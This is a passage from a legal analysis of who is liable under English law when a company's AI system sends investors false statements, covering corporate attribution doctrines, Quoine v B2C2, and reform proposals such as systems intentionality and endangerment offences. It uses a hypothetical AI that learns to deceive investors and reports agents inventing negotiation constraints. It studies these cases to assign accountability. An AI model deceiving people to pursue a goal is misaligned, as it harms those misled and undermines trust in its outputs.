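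Enyo Law's summary of the statement, *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), says that no English authority settles whether an AI system can make a statement "on behalf" of a legal person. But a business may be liable if it presents a chatbot as speaking for it or adopts what the chatbot produces. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* adds that a court would probably treat the output of a chatbot on a business's website as the business's own statement. Someone who merely passes on text as AI-generated, without any knowledge or belief about it, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. The investment company sent the messages as its own correspondence, so on this reasoning it probably made the statements in them.

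That reasoning helps an investor who sues more than it helps a prosecutor. Under section 250, the senior manager must have committed the offence, so the manager personally must have made the statements. The prosecutor could argue that the manager made them by using the system as a tool. English law already treats a person who acts through an innocent agent as having committed the crime. Krook gives the example of a man who poisoned an apple and gave it to his wife, who passed it to their child without knowing it was poisoned. He was guilty of the child's murder and she was not. It is even harder to see a computer program as the real culprit than the wife. But the husband meant to kill someone, whereas the manager only took a risk that the system would send false statements. No court has decided whether the argument covers a person who only took such a risk.

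The statement also covers deceit, the civil wrong closest to the section 89 offence. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports the UKJT's view that a developer or user would be liable only if they meant the system to produce a falsehood, or were reckless about whether its output was true, and also wanted somebody to believe that output. An investor suing for deceit would therefore face much the same difficulty as the prosecutor.

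Other civil claims do not require a guilty mind. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does, because vicarious liability requires another legal person who is liable. A company can, however, be vicariously liable for an employee's negligent use of an AI system. Some duties, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely, are "non-delegable", and whoever owes such a duty is likely to be liable for harm done through AI even if they were not careless in using it. Freshfields quote the UKJT's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for a system's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The investors might therefore recover their money even if nobody is guilty of a crime.

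### The AI system as store manager

An AI system that does one job under supervision is somewhat like Clement, the Northwich shop manager. Suppose Tesco had used software to check its special offers, and the software had recorded them as correct while the wrong packets were on the shelf. Under the 1968 Act, Tesco would still have committed the strict liability offence and pleaded due diligence. The court would have asked whether the people whom the law treated as the company had set up a sound system for choosing, testing and supervising the software.

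Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), a barristers' article about negligence, says a court may need to examine what AI the defendant deployed and tested, whether it took reasonable steps to select a model, and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. Lord Diplock treated due diligence as the converse of negligence, so the same evidence would matter to the due diligence defence. A company that did all this well could escape conviction, as Tesco did. Lord Reid's warning about paper schemes would apply to a company that installed a monitoring system but ignored its alerts.

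Tesco's defence was that the offence was due to "another person", Clement. Software is not a person, so a company whose software caused the offence would have to rely on another of the listed causes, such as an accident or a cause beyond its control. The prosecutor could reply that a company's own software is within its control.

The other difference is that Clement could be prosecuted. Lord Reid relied on this to answer counsel's complaint about small shopkeepers. That answer no longer works if software takes Clement's place, because the company may be acquitted and there may be nobody else to charge.

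Krook similarly likens junior employees who commit crimes unsupervised to an AI agent going rogue. He writes that the doctrine "resolves" the employee cases, but it does so only in the sense that the company is not guilty. A prosecutor can charge the employee instead but cannot charge an AI agent, so the same result leaves a liability gap when an AI agent committed the act.

Krook makes the comparison while discussing a group of users who jointly instruct an AI agent without a chain of command. The identification doctrine does not fit such a group, because it is not a legal person to which a court could attribute anyone's mind, and it has no board or constitution to establish who acts as the group. Krook does not need the doctrine for his own legal analysis, because he would hold each user liable according to what that user knew, intended or could foresee, and apply the law of conspiracy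 to those who agreed on a crime.

He finds a "clear responsibility gap" across his five scenarios, with the party not liable in nine of 20 outcomes. This count overstates the gap because it includes the AI agent as one of the four parties in each scenario. Five of the nine outcomes concern these agents, which could never have been liable. A scenario has a gap only if none of the other three parties is liable.

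### The AI system as directing mind

Suppose the board hands all its investor relations to the system and tells its staff not to interfere. A human with the system's job would probably be a directing mind for that part of the business under Lord Reid's rule for delegates with full discretion. This raises the question of whether the system could be one too.

Lord Reid's premise that a company must act through "living persons" is an obstacle to identifying an AI system with the company. He was not ruling on software, and a later court could say that he was only contrasting companies with people. The reason behind his words would be harder to avoid. The identification doctrine takes a state of mind that a human being already has and treats it as the company's. A board can give a system authority over investor relations, but that does not give the system the knowledge or intention that the criminal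 law requires. A court would first have to hold that software can have mens rea, and no English court has done so. The Law Commission says the question is whether the relevant person had the knowledge, not whether the AI system had it.

Lord Diplock's test, which depends on the company's constitution, leads to the same result. The model articles that many companies now use let directors delegate their powers to a "person or committee", and software is neither.

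Lord Hoffmann's approach in *Meridian* is more flexible because it depends on the purpose of the particular rule. Suppose Meridian's trading software had bought the 5% stake in the New Zealand company without any human noticing. Excusing Meridian for that reason would defeat the disclosure law, as would counting only the board's knowledge. The duty to disclose also arose when the company ought to have known about the stake, so the court could ask what the person in charge of the software should have noticed, without finding that the software itself knew anything. This reasoning would not work for an offence that requires actual knowledge or recklessness.

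If a board gives a human executive full discretion, the company is answerable for that executive's guilty mind, but software given the same discretion has no guilty mind to attribute to it. The directors' own recklessness in handing over control could still make the company guilty. But if they honestly believed the system was safe, automating the job has removed a person whose guilt might have been attributed to the company.

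Parliament could make AI systems legal persons, an option the Law Commission discusses but does not propose. Legal personality alone would not give them mens rea, and it might help companies under a defence like Tesco's, because the system would then be "another person" whom the company could blame. The Commission mentions the danger that developers would use AI systems as "liability shields".

### What the programmer knew

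A court could instead look to the person who wrote the software. The Singapore Court of Appeal did this in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a civil case about cryptocurrency trades. Quoine ran an exchange on which B2C2 traded by computer program. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's side cut off its supply of market prices. Its platform then automatically closed some customers' positions by buying ether from B2C2 at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

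Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the customers were mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew it. Nobody on either side knew about the trades when they happened. The majority held that when a program is deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output, the court should look at what its programmer knew or believed from the writing of the program until the contract was formed. B2C2's programmer had set 10 bitcoin as a fallback price in case market data ran out. He had not known or expected that anyone would trade at that price by mistake, so the defence failed.

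Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have allowed the trades to be reversed because any reasonable trader who learned of them would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. His test would not suit section 89, although it is an attractive way to decide who should keep a windfall. It would make people guilty because of what they would have realised if they had looked, whereas the offence requires them to have known of the falsehood or been aware of the risk.

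The majority's approach works less well for systems that learn. B2C2's programmer chose the fallback price himself, so the court could ask what he was thinking when he chose it. Nobody chose the sentences that the investment company's system sent. According to Deka Chambers, the UKJT statement cites *Quoine* when discussing software developed through machine learning, and suggests that courts will focus on the data that went into it and the testing of its outputs. That suggestion concerns whether someone took reasonable care rather than what they knew, but test records could also help to prove recklessness if they show that someone saw false statements before the launch.

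*Quoine* also avoided the central problem in *Tesco*. B2C2's programmer was a founder and director, so nobody had much reason to doubt that his knowledge was the company's. In a large company, the person who built or tested the system is more likely to be a junior engineer. A criminal court that followed *Quoine* would look at what she knew, but under *Tesco* her knowledge would not count as the company's.

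## Other ways to find a company at fault for what its AI does

Under both the identification doctrine and section 250, a prosecutor has to find a human being with a guilty state of mind, so a company is safer when its most senior people know less. Bant and Faugno (2024), in *Corporate Culture and Systems Intentionality*, sum up the effect as "Ignorance is king and silence is golden." They describe boards that readily admit they had no idea what was going on, and barriers that keep information from anyone who would be held responsible.

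Several legal scholars would ask about the company or its software instead of asking which human knew. The investor example is a hard test for their proposals because the company's AI system learned to send false statements without any employee knowing. Some of the proposals are ways to find the company at fault, while others only determine who pays. They also differ in whether a company still gains by not looking at what its AI system does.

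### Software as part of the company's mind

Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, criticises respondeat superior. This doctrine covers far more employees than the English tests do, but it still requires an employee with a guilty mind. If no employee had a guilty mind, then no directing mind or senior manager did either, so the gap he finds in American law is at least as wide in England.

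In the Corporate Crime Reporter interview *Mihailis Diamantis on the Disappearing Victims of Corporate Crime*, Diamantis gives the example of an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The prosecutor reportedly brought no manslaughter case because no individual Uber employee had the necessary state of mind.

Diamantis (2020), in *The Extended Corporate Mind*, applies the "extended mind thesis" from philosophy to companies. According to this thesis, a mind includes anything that gives enough help with thinking, so an address book or a calculator can be part of one. Diamantis argues that the law must sometimes treat a company as if it "knows" what its servers store and "intends" what its automated systems decide. In a summary for the Oxford Law Blogs, he argues that if a company uses an algorithm to do an employee's job, the company should have the same state of mind in law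 as one whose employees behaved in the same way.

Suppose human sales staff had written the investment company's messages. They had the fund's true returns in front of them but sent out higher figures thousands of times, increasingly often as those figures won customers. A jury would readily infer that they knew the figures were false. On Diamantis's test, the company using software would have known it too, and could be guilty of the section 89 offence.

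Behaviour that is evidence of knowledge in a person is not evidence of the same thing in a language model. A person who repeatedly writes down the wrong figure while looking at the right one has almost certainly noticed, but a language model can produce a plausible false figure without ever comparing it with the true one. Treating stored information as knowledge raises a similar difficulty, since a bank would then "know" the contents of every unopened email it stored.

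Diamantis replies that he wants to remove an incentive and isn't claiming that software has a mind. A company that automates a job can now escape liability that it would face if human staff did the same thing, so it has a reason to automate before it has tested the software properly. This is a good argument for making the company pay, but a weaker one for convicting it of knowing something. Lord Reid's objection to punishing the blameless would also apply to a conviction if the directors had tested the system carefully. The proposal does deal well with deliberate ignorance, because what a company knows would no longer depend on whether anyone reads its files, although the company might respond by keeping fewer of them.

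A company must also have done something wrong, and what its software does is not obviously the company's own act. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) argues that companies answer for their employees because they control them, benefit from their work and are best placed to correct them, and that the same reasons apply to algorithms. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) turns this argument into a test. Under this test, a company "employs" an algorithm that it substantially controls and substantially benefits from, and is liable for the harm the algorithm causes just as if the algorithm were a human employee.

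The investment company would probably meet this test, because it ran the system and gained the business. Applying the test to AI would greatly extend English vicarious liability, but it would achieve much less in criminal law, where Tesco was not held responsible for Clement's fault even though he was its employee. A criminal court would have to treat the system as a directing mind or senior manager, and would still need to find a guilty state of mind, perhaps in the extended mind.

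Control is also easy to dispute when one company trains a system and another uses it. The investment company could argue that it had little control over software it bought from a supplier, and this argument would seem stronger the less it supervised the software. A court could reply that the power to configure a system and switch it off is control, whether or not the company uses that power. Even so, the test mainly determines who bears the loss, and the reason for placing it on the company is the same whether the company was careful or careless. Diamantis (2023), in *Vicarious Liability for AI*, later set out criteria for any model that makes one party answer for an algorithm's harm, and concluded that most of the available models fail them.

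### Reading a company's intentions from its systems

Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, thinks vicarious liability puts fault in the wrong place. With Faugno, she points out that it can make a well-run company liable for one bad employee's conduct, while a badly run company escapes liability if nobody can identify the individual responsible. In *Catching the Corporate Conscience*, Bant proposes "systems intentionality", under which a company's systems, policies and practices show its state of mind. Courts infer what a person intended from what he did because they cannot look inside his mind, and Bant would have them infer a company's intentions from how it operates.

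Under the identification doctrine, a court asks whether a particular person counts as the company. Bant starts instead with the company itself, and its people matter for what they contribute to its systems. On her approach, an automated process is one of the systems through which a company pursues its aims, so it causes no special difficulty. A court does not have to decide whether the software has a mind, or find a human behind each of its outputs.

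In *Rethinking Public Responsibility*, Bant applies the model to Robodebt, an automated scheme that the Australian government ran from 2016 to 2020 to recover supposed debts from people on social security. The government first said the scheme was meant to protect the integrity of the welfare system. Later, as reports of harm emerged, it said there had been an administrative error. Ministers and senior officials pleaded mistake and ignorance, but Bant argues that the scheme's features point to a culpable state of mind in the organisation that went well beyond any individual's mistakes.

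On Bant's account, four judges of the High Court of Australia approved the idea in 2024, in *Productivity Partners v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission*. That case concerned a statute against unconscionable business conduct, not a crime, but she thinks the judges' reasoning may apply more generally. According to Bant and Faugno, the Law Commission said in 2022 that Parliament might consider the model when creating or reforming particular offences, but did not recommend it as an immediate option. The Commission also passed over "corporate culture", an older Australian test on which Bant builds. Australian prosecutors have made little use of that test, partly because it was unclear how to infer a specific state of mind, such as knowledge, from a company's culture.

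In the investor example, the result would depend on facts that the other tests mostly ignore: what the company set the system up to achieve, whether anything in the process checked the figures, and what happened when the first investor complained. If the company had tested the system well and corrected it promptly, its practices would suggest an honest mistake. If it had removed every check and let the system carry on after complaints because sales were rising, they would suggest it was willing to deceive people.

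Some of the uncertainty that affected "corporate culture" remains. A check may be missing because the company did not care whether its statements were true or because nobody thought of it, and negligence is not enough for section 89. Bant and Faugno reply that whether a company takes reasonable precautions is some evidence of its values and intentions. That is convincing for a practice that continues for months despite complaints, but much less so for the first false message.

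Of these proposals, systems intentionality comes closest to finding fault in the company itself. It also gives a company little incentive to avoid checking what its AI does, because a settled practice of not checking is evidence against the company.

### A formula for what a company knows

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, wants to measure a company's knowledge by how quickly and reliably it can find something out. On this view, a director's ignorance of a fact is harder to excuse if a search would have found it in a few milliseconds than if a team of archivists would have needed a month.

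The measure applies to one proposition at a time, such as "our system is sending investors false figures". Each way of checking the proposition gets a score:

score = (1 − error rate) ÷ (1 + time taken ÷ reference time)

The reference time is a standard that depends on the context, and a check that takes exactly that long has its score halved. The company's "organisational knowledge metric" is the best score among all the checks available to it, whether or not it ran them. If that score reaches a threshold, the company is deemed to know the proposition. Perrier uses a threshold of 0.7 in a simulation.

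Suppose the investment company has two ways to check its messages, and the reference time is one hour. These figures are invented.

| Available check | Time | Error rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff compare messages with the accounts | 10 hours | 2% | 0.98 ÷ 11 = 0.09 |
| Software compares messages with the accounts | 6 minutes | 12% | 0.88 ÷ 1.1 = 0.80 |

The software finds the right entry in the accounts 95% of the time, summarises it correctly 98% of the time and makes the right comparison 95% of the time. If errors in the three steps are independent, it gets all three right about 88% of the time (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.95). The company is deemed to know that the figures are false because its score is the better of the two, 0.80.

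If the reference time is ten minutes, however, the software's score falls to 0.55 and the company no longer counts as "knowing", although the company itself has not changed. A court would have to choose the reference time and the threshold, and decide which checks were really available. It would also need evidence of the error rates. Perrier proposes getting this from "validation certificates" that record how each check performed in testing.

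The harder decision is what the score means in law. Perrier distinguishes several states of mind:

- A company has actual knowledge if it ran a check that scores highly enough.
- It has constructive knowledge, meaning that it ought to have known, if such a check was available and it did not run it.
- It is wilfully blind if it deliberately avoided a cheap and nearly certain check.
- It is reckless if it used a system despite clear evidence that the system was unreliable.

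The investment company ran neither check, so its 0.80 shows at most that it ought to have known. That is not enough for section 89, so we again have to ask which human knew.

The formula can also give a company a score too low for actual knowledge even when the company has found the information. If the staff spent ten hours on their check and found the false figures, anyone would say that the company knew, but its score for that check would still be 0.09. The same thing happens in Perrier's simulation, which compares two imaginary companies searching 62 documents. In one task, the old-fashioned company finds the right documents without error, but takes 5.9 seconds and scores 0.63, below the threshold. The modern company takes 2.06 seconds and scores 0.83. The formula measures how easily a company could find something out, which is useful evidence of knowledge but not the same as knowledge.

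Under this measure, a company gains nothing by leaving a good check unused, but it may gain by never building one, because its best score then stays low. Perrier would treat a persistently low capacity to discover important facts as evidence of negligence. That would remove the advantage in claims based on negligence, but not for offences that require knowledge.

### Describing the software differently

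Calling AI systems "autonomous" can make the liability gap look larger than it is. A lawyer who says that the investment company's system decided to lie leaves out the people who set it up. The company put a program to work winning customers, set up no check on whether its messages were true, and removed the staff who would have read them. Those are three human decisions that the lawyer can investigate.

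The choice of description can affect how judges reason. In defamation cases about search engines, judges who found that the company had not published a result tended to stress that no human had taken part in producing it. In *Trkulja v Google (No 5)*, an Australian judge instead held that Google intended to publish what its automated systems produced, "because that was what they were designed to do". (The cases also differed on their facts, such as whether Google had notice of the material.)

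This correction is helpful, but it can show that someone made a decision without showing that they had a guilty mind. The person who removed the human check may honestly have thought the system was reliable. There may also be no one who chose what the system would say. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay ran 100 simulated negotiations between two AI agents over a software licence. The agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

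Gervais and Nay separate the question of *status*, whether an AI system is a legal person, from that of *attribution*, whether its conduct has legal consequences for somebody. They would let a court treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, depending on five factors:

- how independently the system acts;
- how persistently it pursues a goal;
- whether its design leads people to rely on it;
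- how hard its behaviour is to explain;
- how risky the setting is.

The conduct then counts against the humans or companies responsible for the system. The investment company's system would score highly on most of these factors, so the company could struggle to deny in a civil claim that the messages were its own.

Gervais and Nay reject the possible criticism that attribution in effect makes the system a legal person. They argue that a legal person has a general status, with rights as well as duties, whereas attribution works one legal rule at a time and leaves responsibility with a human or company. A system's conduct might therefore count as intentional in tort but not in crime. They are right that attribution does not require legal personality, but for the same reason it does not supply the guilty mind that section 89 requires.

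For crimes, they look instead at the decision to deploy the system. Evidence that AI agents deceive people in pursuit of a goal makes it harder for whoever deployed one to deny awareness of the risk, and refusing to run available tests may support a finding of wilful blindness. This approach identifies real fault and discourages deliberate ignorance. But it depends on an individual's awareness, which a prosecutor in England would still have to attribute to the company.

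Mukherjee and Chang's *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes gathering evidence from the AI system, using its goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its predictive processing as a proxy for foresight, and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. A causal graph then connects the system's behaviour to its developers, the people who adapted it, the company that deployed it and its users, so that a court can divide the blame among them.

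The three proxies are not equally good. Someone decided what safeguards the investment company's system would have, so their absence is direct evidence about a human choice. The system's ability to predict that a false statement would persuade an investor is very weak evidence of what any human foresaw. Mukherjee and Chang stress that they are proposing a way to find evidence about the people behind the software, not a finding that the software is guilty. Used in that way, it could help with any of the other tests. The question of who knew would remain, but the proxies might help a prosecutor find the answer.

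### Strict liability, or nobody's crime

Parliament could avoid these difficulties by making it an offence for a company's AI system to send investors a false statement, whatever anyone knew. The investment company would be guilty as soon as its system sent the first false message. But a company that had tested its system for a year would be just as guilty as one that had not tested it at all. Strict liability on its own punishes a company without finding it at fault, and Lord Reid's objection applies to it most plainly.

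A due diligence defence would answer much of that objection, and would give the company a strong reason to test and monitor the system and to keep the records. Courts would not have to decide what a company or its software "knew", as they would under the more ambitious theories. But the defence would bring back the problem in *Tesco* of whose care counts as the company's, so Parliament would have to specify this or require the company to show that its organisation as a whole was careful.

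In *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, Petrin (2026) suggests that AI may eventually push the law towards accountability centred on the company, with managers' personal fault playing only a marginal role. A due diligence offence of this kind would be a step in that direction.

The other simple option is to accept that some harm done through AI is not a crime by anyone. Gervais and Nay warn that stretching mens rea too far could damage the criminal law's credibility, and they would often prefer civil liability or regulatory penalties. If the investment company tested its system properly and nobody foresaw the false statements, it is hard to say who deserves punishment. This option is much less attractive if the company did not test the system because it preferred not to find out about any problems.

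For such cases, Gervais and Nay suggest endangerment offences, which would punish deploying an inadequately controlled AI system in a high-risk setting even if no harm followed. They would keep these offences narrow to avoid discouraging useful innovation. If Parliament modelled such an offence for organisations on the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a prosecutor would have to prove serious failings by senior management, but not that anyone knew about a false statement.
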